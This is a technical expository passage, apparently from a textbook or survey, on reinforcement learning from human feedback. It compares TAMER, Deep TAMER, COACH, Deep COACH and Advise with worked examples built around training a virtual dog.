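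The version Knox and Stone tested uses a linear model. A list of features $f(s,a)$ describes each state and action, and the prediction is the weighted sum $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. In Tetris, the features describe how a placement changes the board. In Mountain Car, they measure how close the car's position and speed are to a set of reference points. Similar situations share features, so a single press also changes the predictions for ones the agent hasn't met yet.

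When actions come too fast for the trainer to judge separately, the algorithm gives each one a share $c_i$ of the press, calculated from the delay distribution described earlier. It then minimises the squared difference between the press and a weighted average of the predictions:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\Big]^2$$

For the linear model, this gives the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\Big[h - w \cdot \bar{f}\,\Big]\,\bar{f}, \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_i c_i\,f(s_i,a_i)$$

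In the Mountain Car example, three actions receive 25, 37.5 and 37.5 per cent of the credit. If the model stores a separate prediction for each action, all three start at 0 and α is 0.2, one "good" raises them to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer meant only one of these actions, and they concede that this will sometimes be wrong. The assumption is wrong when a press refers to the agent's next action, as much of the praise from Sophie's trainers did in the kitchen experiment.

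In 2011, Knox and Stone changed the procedure so that each time step produces one training example. The example's label is the sum of the shares that the time step receives from all nearby presses, so a burst of presses produces a larger label than a single press.

TAMER has no separate mechanism for exploration. If the dog walks through the flower bed and the trainer presses "bad", the predicted feedback for that route falls below the predictions for the others, and the dog tries one of them next time. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in Tetris and Mountain Car, but they accept that the agent needs another way to choose when the trainer hasn't thought of some actions or can't evaluate them. Praise can also stop exploration too early. A dog that tries the long path first and is told "good" will keep taking it until the trainer punishes it, and people are more inclined to praise than to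 punish.

### Deep TAMER

In Bowling, Deep TAMER's only input is the screen. Each state consists of the two most recent images, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. In a 15-minute training session, the trainer presses a feedback button roughly 1,000 times, which is far too few to train a large network from scratch.

Warnell and colleagues trained most of the network before the trainer gave any feedback. They collected screens from a program playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each state to 100 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the images from those numbers. This requires no human labels, because the correct output is the original input. They then fixed the encoder's 76,035 parameters and added a small network with two layers of 16 units and one output per action. Only this second network, with roughly 2,000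 weights, learns from the trainer. Because the encoder learns what is useful for redrawing the screen, it may leave out a small object that matters for the task.

They also changed the loss. TAMER compares the press with the average prediction for the recent actions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately:

$$L_{\text{deep}} = \sum_i c_i\,\big[h - \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

Suppose two actions each receive half the credit for a press of +1, and their current predictions are 2 and 0. The average is already 1, so TAMER leaves both predictions unchanged. Deep TAMER moves both towards 1, lowering the first and raising the second. Warnell and colleagues suggest that their loss better reflects the intuition that feedback applies to individual actions. But it gives an irrelevant action the same target as the action that earned the praise, and the network can learn to distinguish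 them only from other presses.

The Bowling agent acts about 20 times a second, so a delay window of 3.8 seconds covers 76 actions, all with the same target. As the network is fitted to many presses, its prediction for an action approaches the average feedback that arrives over the next few seconds. The window therefore makes the prediction reflect some of an action's later consequences, which the original argument left to the trainer to consider.

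The third change is a feedback replay buffer, which stores every press together with the actions in its window. The network learns from each new press immediately and from a random sample of stored presses every ten steps. Trainers pressed about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback. With these changes, the agents outscored most of their trainers at the game.

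Feedback is simple to reuse in TAMER because the target is the press itself, which never changes. In Q-learning, the target also includes an estimate of the next state's value, which the agent must keep recalculating. But an old press is useful only if the trainer would still give it, and the buffer in Warnell and colleagues' experiment kept every press. Suppose the trainer gave the long path 20 "goods" early in training, then 10 "bads" after coming to expect better. A model fitted equally to all 30 presses predicts +0.33, while the step-by-step regression described earlier, with α = 0.2, predicts about −0.79. Deep TAMER's immediate updates reduce this lag but do not eliminate it.

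### What the learned function represents

Researchers disagree about what $\hat{H}$ is. In 2011, Knox and Stone called human feedback more similar to an action value than to an ordinary reward. In 2014, however, they described $\hat{H}$ as a model of reward used with a discount factor of 0, which makes it "also an action-value function". MacGlashan and colleagues say that, because the agent chooses myopically, the feedback it receives can be thought of as samples of $Q^*$, the action value under the best possible policy. Zhang and colleagues instead equate it with $Q^{\pi_H}$, the action value under the policy $\pi_H$ that the trainer has in mind.

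None of this affects an agent that simply takes the action with the highest prediction. The choice matters when a designer uses the model for something else, such as planning. Suppose the dog's trainer gives feedback equal to the action value at every step. On the short path, this is 8.1, then 9, then 10. If the designer treats these numbers as rewards and adds them up with γ = 0.9, each step contributes 8.1 after discounting:

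$$8.1 + 0.9 \times 9 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 24.3$$

The same calculation gives 12 for the flower bed and 5 × 6.56 = 32.8 for the long path. The agent would choose the long path because the sum counts the goal again at each extra step. Adding up the feedback would be correct if it were reward.

The choice also matters when the agent has a programmed reward as well as a trainer. Knox and Stone tested four ways of combining them in Mountain Car and in Cart Pole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A standard learning algorithm supplied the action values $Q$, and a number β set the influence of the trainer's model:

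| Method | How it uses the trainer's model |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to the programmed reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to $Q$, both when choosing actions and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to $Q$ only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability β |

In both tasks, action biasing and control sharing outperformed the standard algorithm alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at the end. Reward shaping made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even at the best β tested. Knox and Stone concluded that the model helps most when it directly influences the choice of action and least when it changes what the agent learns from the programmed reward.

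The result favours treating $\hat{H}$ as a ranking of actions over treating it as reward, but the evidence is limited. The Cart Pole model came from a single trainer, one of the researchers. Advice about which action to take may also be easier to use than a changed reward, whatever the trainer meant by the feedback.

The difference between $Q^*$ and $Q^{\pi_H}$ is smaller. Both require the trainer to have some reward function in mind. They are equal if the trainer's intended policy is the best one for that function, and differ when the trainer has missed a better option. Suppose the long path passes a gap in the hedge through which the dog could reach the goal on its second step. The long path is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the best continuation, more than the short path's 8.1. A trainer who doesn't know about the gap judges the long path by the route they expect, which is worth 6.56, and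 teaches the dog to take the short one. $Q^{\pi_H}$ describes this trainer's feedback better, because people can only judge an action by what they expect to follow it.

In all three accounts, the function does not change as the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that if feedback is an action's value under a fixed ideal policy, it can't depend on what the agent currently does.

### What the agent gains and loses by not planning

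Because TAMER reduces the problem to supervised learning, designers can use established methods for choosing a model and its features. Knox and Stone note that the corresponding methods for estimating long-run values are less mature. The agent also does not estimate a return, so it has no incentive to delay reaching the goal by repeating a cycle of actions that yields positive reward.

The disadvantage is that the agent doesn't learn the goal of the task, as the test with the blocked route showed. Knox and Stone note that this forces the trainer to micromanage. The agent also can't adapt old feedback to a changed environment. Praise for the short path reflected both that trampling flowers is bad and that this route avoided them. If someone moved the flower bed, an agent that had learned these two things separately could keep the first and update the second.

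Silence is also a problem. The original TAMER ignores it, so a trainer who only praises correct actions does nothing to discourage mistakes. In their later grid experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step and counted silence as zero. With α = 0.2, five silent repetitions reduce a prediction of 1 to 0.33, which is below that of an alternative predicted at 0.5. The agent would then abandon an action that the trainer had stopped praising only because the agent seemed to have learned it.

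### When praise makes an action less likely

Praise itself can have the same effect. Suppose a trainer has taught a robot to stay where it is by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, so that the prediction for "stay" is 5. The prediction for "forward" is 3. The robot stays, and the trainer confirms this with a single press of +1. With a step size of 0.6, the new prediction for "stay" is

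$$5 + 0.6 \times (1 - 5) = 2.6$$

This is less than 3, so the robot moves forward.

A smaller step size only delays the failure. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction falls from 5 to 4.2, 3.56, 3.05 and 2.64, so the fourth press makes the robot move. Repeated single presses eventually bring the prediction close to 1, whatever the step size.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they showed it the ball alone and used many rapid presses to reward it for staying. Then they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward.

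Regression assumes that feedback measures how good an action is, so a weak signal after many strong ones counts as evidence that the action is worse than the model had predicted. The trainer more likely meant that staying was still right and that one press was enough to say so. Punishing the robot for moving forward can correct this error but cause another, because the update also changes the weights for the cylinder's features, which the robot needs to move forward when it sees the cylinder alone.

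MacGlashan and colleagues designed this scenario to bring out the problem, and they report that TAMER consistently unlearned the behaviour in it. They also saw forgetting in all five of the behaviours they tried to teach the robot, and had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching something new. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately gave less praise as a behaviour became established, which is the pattern most likely to cause trouble for TAMER. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, an earlier paper by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes using TAMER to teach a physical robot several behaviours without changing the algorithm, so forgetting is a weakness that does not always prevent learning.

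Two changes to the algorithm could reduce this problem. A designer could count any burst of praise as +1, though the trainer could then no longer express strong approval. If the model stores a separate number for each action, no prediction can exceed 1, so no "good" can lower one. If actions share features, the predictions for two objects can still add up to more than 1. The designer could also skip the update when a "good" would lower a prediction or a "bad" would raise one, but then only punishment would bring down predictions that have become too high.

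A replay buffer would help too, because the model keeps relearning from the earlier bursts. If it has stored ten labels of 5 and one of 1 for "stay", their average is 4.64, still well above 3. But the buffer also preserves judgements that the trainer has abandoned, which causes the inertia described above.

The designer could also drop the prediction from the update and add α times the feedback to the action's score. MacGlashan and colleagues used this rule for TAMER in their computer simulations, but not on the robot. Under this rule, praise always makes an action more likely, but the score no longer predicts feedback and can grow without limit. The agent would then be slow to unlearn old behavior, like the virtual dogs that added up all past feedback in the experiments by Chuang and colleagues.

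## Feedback read as advantage over current behaviour: COACH

COACH treats a trainer's feedback as a comparison between what the agent has just done and what it usually does. "Good" means "better than usual", so the algorithm makes the action more likely, without predicting feedback or planning ahead. The argument for this approach starts from the empirical claim that trainers give different feedback for the same action depending on how the learner has been behaving.

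### The same step after three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the claim with a virtual dog-training task whose layout inspired the three routes in our example. They recruited trainers online, told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them how each kind of dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

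After every step, the trainer set a slider whose labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The slider started in the middle, at "do nothing", and the researchers coded its position from −50 to 50. Each trainer watched three walks, the first two of which differed between groups. On the third, every dog made the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The table gives the feedback for the first step of that third walk.

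| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Shortest route | −10.8 | −18 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

The group whose dog had improved differed from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. A fixed function of state and action, such as the one TAMER tries to learn, cannot produce both praise and punishment for the same step.

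The feedback matches the advantage less closely. In our example, the long path's advantage is positive for a dog that always crosses the bed, zero for one that always takes the long path, and negative for one that always takes the short path. The trainers' feedback had the same sign as the advantage in the first and last cases. If feedback were advantage, trainers whose dog carried on as before would have averaged zero, but they gave the lowest feedback of all. They may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback, or compared its behaviour with what they had hoped for by then.

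The design leaves other questions open. Trainers used a slider that waited for an answer after every step, which differs from pressing one of two buttons while a robot moves. The dogs were pre-programmed, so the feedback had no effect on them. MacGlashan and colleagues analysed a single step, from which a trainer had to guess the rest of the route. The trainers also disagreed with one another. In the improving group, the mean is so far below the median that some of them must have punished the improvement.

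Researchers still cite the experiment for both conclusions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that alter rewards during learning, credits it with showing that feedback depends on the learner's policy, and adds that an advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. The experiment supports the first conclusion more strongly than the second, because many quantities besides the advantage change with the policy.

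### Why praise declines

Before the virtual-dog experiment, the main evidence for policy-dependent feedback was that trainers give less of it as training goes on. This would happen if feedback followed the advantage, since a learner that already acts well has little room to improve, but it would also happen if trainers got tired. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the experiment's result, because every trainer had watched the same number of walks, and tiredness should weaken feedback rather than reverse its sign.

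Ho and colleagues followed the decline over a longer period in a 2019 study. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog that was pre-programmed to improve for four days and then walk the correct path perfectly for seven. On a scale from −1 to 1, feedback for the correct steps before the goal fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged about 0.43 on the twelfth day. The true advantage would have been zero throughout the perfect days, because the dog was only doing what it always did. This experiment doesn't rule out fatigue either, since a tired participant could leave the slider near "doing nothing".

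Persistent praise fits a rival account better. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback works best when the learner takes it as information about an action's value. In one of their examples, a mother encourages a toddler who is trying to open a box, then leaves. A child who only wanted praise would stop trying, but a child who took the praise to mean "this will work" would carry on. Under this account, a trainer has no reason to stop praising a good action once the learner has mastered it. But value alone doesn't explain why one group praised the same detour that another group punished. Trainers may judge an action partly on its own value and partly against the learner's current behaviour, in proportions that these experiments don't measure.

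The trainers of Deep COACH, a version of the algorithm for neural networks, also gave less feedback as their agents improved. Early on, they mostly pressed "bad". According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the trainers were two of the researchers, so this is weak evidence about ordinary trainers.

### What advantage feedback looks like

MacGlashan and colleagues also chose the advantage because it fits how professional trainers give feedback. Trainers taught behaviour analysis, the study of how consequences shape behaviour, vary their feedback in ways that a fixed reward cannot reproduce. They reward a good action less as the learner adopts it, respond more strongly to large changes than to small ones, and praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement but punish it later.

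An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues shows that the advantage has all of these properties. Suppose a dog takes the short path with probability $p$ and otherwise crosses the flower bed. The advantage of the short path is

$$8.1 - [\,8.1p + 3(1-p)\,] = 5.1\,(1-p)$$

The advantage of taking the path is 4.59 when the dog takes it one time in ten, 0.51 when it does so nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does. A trainer who reduces praise in the same way can stop giving feedback once the dog behaves well, without announcing that training is over.

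The size of the advantage also indicates which lessons matter most. For a dog that always crosses the bed, the short path has an advantage of 5.10 and the long path 3.56, so both deserve praise, but the short path deserves more. The long path's advantage becomes negative once the dog's average return exceeds 6.56. If the dog rarely tries the long path, this happens when it takes the short path about 70 per cent of the time. Until then, praise for the long path guides the dog towards better behaviour, even if it has not yet found the short path.

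### Deriving the update

COACH uses feedback to change the policy directly. To see which feedback makes this work, start from the expected return $\rho$ from a fixed starting state, which is that state's value. A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \big[\nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

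The policy's parameters θ do not affect the rewards or the transition function. They affect an action value only through the value of the next state, so $\nabla Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V^{\pi}(s')$. The second term is therefore the original expression again, one step later and discounted by γ. Substituting repeatedly leaves a sum over all the states that the agent may visit:

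$$\nabla\rho = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad d^{\pi}(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,P(S_t = s)$$

This is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and others published in 1999. The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ counts how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits discounted.

An agent can't try every action at once, but it can estimate the sum from the actions it takes. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi(a \mid s)$ turns the inner sum into an average over the agent's own choices. After each action, the agent can then make the update

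$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,f, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid s,a] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

This is the COACH update, with $f$ standing for the trainer's feedback. The fraction equals $\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$, so the rule is the policy gradient update introduced earlier with feedback in place of ψ. The quantity $v(s)$ can be anything that depends only on the state. As noted earlier, it cancels on average:

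$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Feedback equals the action value when $v(s)$ is zero and the advantage when $v(s)$ is the state value. The expected update is the same in both cases.

COACH's name comes from actor-critic algorithms. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learned component that estimates state values. After each step, the critic computes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. If the critic's value estimates are correct, this number equals the advantage on average. If a dog's current state has a value of 3.87, entering the flower bed gives −6 + 0.9 × 10 − 3.87 = −0.87. COACH replaces the learned critic with the trainer, who supplies this number.

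Consider such a dog, which takes the bed, the short path and the long path with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its policy is a softmax: it stores a preference $\theta_b$ for each route $b$ and chooses routes with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_b}$. Averaged over the dog's choices, COACH changes each preference in proportion to

$$\pi(b)\,\big[f(b) - \bar f\,\big], \qquad \bar f = \sum_a \pi(a)\,f(a)$$

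The three advantages are −0.87, +4.23 and +2.69, and their average, weighted by the action probabilities, is zero. The preferences therefore change in proportion to −0.69, +0.42 and +0.27. If the trainer reports the action values 3, 8.1 and 6.56 instead, the weighted average of the feedback is 3.87. Subtracting it gives the same advantages, so the preferences change by the same amounts.

### Real-time COACH

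The basic update assumes that feedback for an action arrives before the next action. Real-time COACH, the version for live trainers, allows for delay and silence. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It picks an action according to the policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any presses since the previous step to get $f$.
3. It multiplies an eligibility trace $e$ by λ and adds the gradient for the action the agent took $d$ steps earlier.
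4. It changes the policy's parameters by $\alpha f e$.

The trace is a fading record of recent actions, and step 3 updates it by the rule

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla\log\pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$$

For ordinary presses on their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues combined the six-step shift with λ = 0.95. The action six steps before a press gets full weight. For earlier actions, the weight halves about every 0.45 seconds, so an action 0.8 seconds before the press still gets 40 per cent. The trace thus covers the usual range of human delays without an estimate of how likely each delay is.

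A trainer may also want to reward a long sequence of behaviour, so the algorithm keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses between them. On the robot's controller, the buttons for +1 and −1 used the short trace, and a third button, worth +4, used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to lose half its weight. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, a single press of +4 could credit nearly everything the robot had done.

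When the trainer gives no feedback, $f$ = 0 and the policy doesn't change, which suits a trainer who has stopped praising a behaviour the agent has learned. Repeated presses add up. With TAMER, a weak "good" after many strong ones made the robot forget the behaviour. This cannot happen with COACH, because it doesn't compare a press with a prediction.

To make the robot respond faster, MacGlashan and colleagues ran a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly, without the correction that the gradient of the policy makes for the other actions. With one preference per route, this means adding $\alpha f$ to the preference for the chosen route and leaving the others alone. The average change is then proportional to $\pi(b)f(b)$. True advantages still give −0.69, +0.42 and +0.27, because their average is already zero. But action values give +2.4, +0.81 and +0.66, so the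 preference for the flower bed grows fastest. Unlike the original update, the variant therefore needs feedback with the right zero point.

It also brings COACH close to TAMER. With a table of preferences, COACH's update matches the simplified TAMER rule described earlier, and the two algorithms differ only in how the agent chooses an action from the scores and how far back in time each press applies.

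### Deep COACH

Deep COACH replaces the robot's hand-built image features with a neural network that takes the screen of the video game Minecraft as input. Like Deep TAMER, it uses feedback to train only a small network on top of a pre-trained encoder. The feedback is −1, 0 or 1, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes these values as merely a guide to the direction of the update.

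A trainer in these experiments gave fewer than 100 presses, so the algorithm has to reuse them. It stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a press, rather than one continuous trace, because the gradients in a trace soon go out of date as the policy changes. At every time step, it draws 16 windows at random, recomputes a trace for each under the current policy, multiplies each trace by the value of its press and averages the results. With λ = 0.35, the last action in a window has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.35 and the one before that 0.12.

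The stored actions came from older policies, which may have been more likely or less likely to take them than the current policy is. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each gradient by an importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If the dog had a 0.1 probability of taking the long path when it took it, and that probability is now 0.5, the gradient for that walk is multiplied by five.

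The other addition is an entropy term. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy is 0.64 for the dog with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.10, the maximum, for a dog that chooses at random. Deep COACH adds the gradient of the entropy, multiplied by 1.5, to every update, which keeps the probabilities close together. A few presses can then change which action is most likely, so the trainer soon sees an effect.

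The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could make it stop. According to the paper, this probably happened because the agent mapped a large input directly to a few actions. The softmax would also contribute, because when the agent takes an action with probability $\pi(a)$, a "bad" lowers that action's preference by $\alpha(1-\pi(a))$. The reduction is 0.2α at a probability of 0.8 but only 0.01α at 0.99, so the agent is slowest to unlearn its most probable actions.

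A drawback of the entropy term is that it acts at every step, so the policy no longer stays the same when the trainer is silent. Only the stored presses preserve the learned behaviour.

Deep COACH also departs from the theory by always taking the most likely action, whereas the importance ratio assumes that the agent chose at random with the recorded probability. Deep COACH does this anyway because a trainer would struggle to judge an agent that kept switching between actions.

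### What two buttons lose

The derivation allows feedback of any size, but a trainer with two buttons can send only +1 or −1. For the dog that usually crosses the bed, the signs of the three advantages are −1, +1 and +1, and their average, weighted by how often the dog takes each action, is −0.6. The table compares the resulting changes in preference with those from true advantages.

| Route | Probability | Advantage | Change from true advantages | Change from signs |
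|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 0.8 | −0.87 | −0.69 | −0.32 |
| Short path | 0.1 | +4.23 | +0.42 | +0.16 |
| Long path | 0.1 | +2.69 | +0.27 | +0.16 |

The dog still learns from the signs to avoid the bed, but at first the short and long paths both earn "good". Because the two paths start with equal probabilities, they stay equally likely on average while this lasts. The trainer starts to punish the long path only when the dog's average return passes 6.56. By then the dog takes each path about 41 per cent of the time and the bed about 18 per cent. From that point only the short path earns praise, and the dog begins to prefer it.

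In this example, signs delay learning but don't misdirect it. The same is true whenever the trainer gets every sign right. The average feedback always lies between −1 and 1, so better-than-average actions become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, and every such change raises the expected return.

This guarantee can fail when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose a plank across a pond gets the dog to the goal slightly faster than usual nine times in ten, an improvement of 1. One time in ten, the dog falls in the water, which is worse than usual by 20. The advantage of taking the plank is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. A trainer who waits to see each outcome before pressing "good" or "bad" gives nine "goods" for every "bad", an average of +0.8, and teaches the dog to use the plank. The trainers in the Bowling experiment with Deep TAMER also waited for outcomes.

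A trainer can show how large an advantage is by pressing more or less often, because the derivation only requires feedback to be right on average. If they press "good" after 42 per cent of walks along the short path and 27 per cent along the long path, and "bad" after 9 per cent of walks through the bed, the average feedback is about a tenth of the advantage. COACH then learns as it would from true advantages with a smaller step size. The number of presses fell in the Deep COACH experiments, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that trainers press more often for larger advantages.

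Signs also cause trouble when the algorithm reuses old feedback. Suppose the dog has improved and now takes the bed, the short path and the long path with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its state value is 7.44, so the long path has an advantage of −0.88. If the buffer held true advantages from earlier in training, they would differ from the current ones by the same amount for every route. With the correct importance ratios, that difference would cancel, and the stored feedback would change the preference for the long path by −0.09. The stored signs change it by +0.02 instead, because they include praise for the long path that the trainer would no longer give.

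### What the trainer has to estimate

Ho and colleagues' 2019 study suggests that people can estimate a learner's policy well in a simple task. After each day, participants rated the dog's current ability, and in two experiments these ratings correlated on average at 0.95 and 0.93 with the dog's actual probability of choosing correctly. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were much less accurate, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. The advantage depends on current ability, which people estimated more accurately. But participants gave only one rating for a whole day rather than an estimate for every state, and a robot's trainer doesn't know exactly what the robot's camera picks up.

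Some errors in a trainer's feedback do no harm. Suppose a trainer believes that the dog always crosses the bed, when it does so 80 per cent of the time. They put the state's value at 3 and give feedback of 0, +5.10 and +3.56. Each number is too high by 0.87, but the error is the same for every action, so it cancels and the preferences still change by −0.69, +0.42 and +0.27. For the same reason, COACH tolerates a trainer who is equally generous about every action in a state, although with a trace, generosity at later steps also affects earlier actions. The error matters more with two buttons, because the trainer stays silent when the dog crosses the bed and the changes shrink to −0.16, +0.08 and +0.08, half of what correct signs would give.

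This error is inevitable when an agent always takes its most likely action. A trainer watching Deep COACH control our dog would see it cross the bed every time. If the trainer reported the advantage exactly, they would give no feedback, because the dog was doing no worse than usual, and the dog would not learn to change. Deep COACH can learn because its trainers punish consistently poor behaviour, as people did in the virtual-dog experiment, instead of reporting the advantage.

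### What the convergence result guarantees

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that if feedback meets the condition in the derivation, COACH converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would raise the expected return. The theorem also assumes that later visits to a state count for less, through the factor $\gamma^t$ in $d^{\pi}(s)$. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* points out that COACH omits this factor. At γ = 0.9, an update ten steps into an episode should have 35 per cent of the weight of the first, but COACH weights them equally. If the policy has separate action preferences for each state, the omission mainly affects how fast the agent learns in each, but if states share parameters, as in a neural network, it can change which behaviour the agent settles on.

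The same paper proposes a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$ and uses a trace that never fades, so it credits every press to all earlier actions in the episode. This does not spoil learning when the feedback is advantage, because the advantages of the agent's later choices average to zero whatever state an action leads to. Later presses therefore add noise to the update without changing its expected direction. The paper uses this to prove that E-COACH converges, though only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some changes would still improve the policy.

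Comparing an action with current behaviour can keep the agent from finding something better. Suppose a dog that always takes the long path discovers a gate. If it pushes the gate and walks through, it reaches the goal on the second step, for a return of 9. If it turns back to the long path after pushing the gate, it arrives on the seventh step, for a return of 5.31. The dog currently turns back 95 per cent of the time, so the value of pushing the gate is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 5.31 = 5.50. The value of its current behaviour is 6.56, so the advantage of pushing the gate is 5.50 − 6.56 = −1.06.

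A trainer who reports the advantage presses "bad" when the dog pushes the gate, even though the best route begins there. "Bad" remains the correct signal until the dog walks through the open gate about a third of the time, but the dog has little chance to learn to walk through while the trainer discourages it from pushing the gate. A trainer who assumes that the dog will walk through values the push at 9 and presses "good". That trainer has misjudged the dog's policy but is more likely to teach it the best route.

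## Feedback read as a label for the correct action

A trainer's signal may indicate only whether an action was correct, not how good it was. On this reading, the trainer has a correct action in mind for each state, and "good" or "bad" is evidence about whether the agent has just taken it. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm built on this idea that calculates how likely each action is to be correct, allowing for the trainer's mistakes.

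### Counting labels

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that each press matches it only with probability $C$. Before any feedback, an action is as likely to be correct as not. If the action then receives $g$ "goods" and $b$ "bads", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct:

$$\frac{C^{g}(1-C)^{b}}{C^{g}(1-C)^{b}+(1-C)^{g}C^{b}} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = g-b$$

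With $C$ = 0.8, one "good" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98, while a single "bad" gives 0.2. If $C$ = 0.5, the trainer gives feedback at random and the probability stays at 0.5. Only the difference between the counts matters, so ten "goods" and eight "bads" also give 0.94, although the $C$ of a trainer with that record is probably much lower than 0.8.

This formula treats each action separately, so several can be correct. Griffith and colleagues mostly assume that the trainer has just one in mind, in which case a label on one action also says something about the others. The probability of each action is then proportional to

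$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j} \;\propto\; \Big(\frac{C}{1-C}\Big)^{\Delta_a}$$

Suppose the dog has tried the flower bed and the long path once each and got a "bad" both times. With $C$ = 0.8, those two routes each have a weight of ¼, and the short path has a weight of 1. The dog is therefore 67 per cent sure that the short path is correct, although it has never taken it.

The expression simplifies to a softmax in which each press adds or subtracts $\ln[C/(1-C)]$, or 1.39 when $C$ = 0.8. For a single state and immediate presses, this is the same calculation as the COACH variant that adds α times the feedback to an action's preference. Reading feedback as a label lets the step size be interpreted as a measure of the trainer's reliability, and it changes what the trainer has to press.

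A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect converts them to values. The count is one number per action, but it measures the strength of the evidence that the action is correct. If two actions have counts of 5 and 1, the first is more likely to be correct, but the counts don't measure how much better it is.

### The long path is always wrong

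In the dog example, the long path's action value lies between those of the other two routes, and its advantage changes from positive to negative as the dog improves. If feedback is read as a label for the correct action, the long path is labeled "bad" throughout training, because the short path is the correct route.

The learner loses some information under this reading. The long path and the flower bed receive the same label, so if a fence closes the short path, the dog has no reason to prefer one to the other. A dog that switches from trampling the flowers to taking the long path also gets a "bad", even though it has improved.

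In return, the trainer doesn't have to estimate what the dog usually does, and old labels stay valid as the dog learns. For example, when the dog first pushes the gate to the quicker route, a trainer who reports the advantage presses "bad", while one who labels correct actions presses "good".

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) argues that labels are also easier for the trainer to give. To report a sum of future rewards, a person would have to track everything likely to follow and make the penalty for an action that creates a problem larger than the total reward for the later actions that limit the damage. In some tasks, such as dancing, the moves themselves are the goal and the dancer may finish in the same place whatever happens, so a comment on a step is almost by definition about that step. The argument is weaker for choosing a route, because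 the trainer must still look ahead to know which one is correct.

### Combining labels with environmental reward

Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for an agent that also receives a programmed reward. Their agent learns from the reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent estimates the probability that each action is best by repeatedly drawing a value for every action from these distributions and counting how often each action's value is highest. It then multiplies these probabilities by the probabilities from the trainer's labels and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

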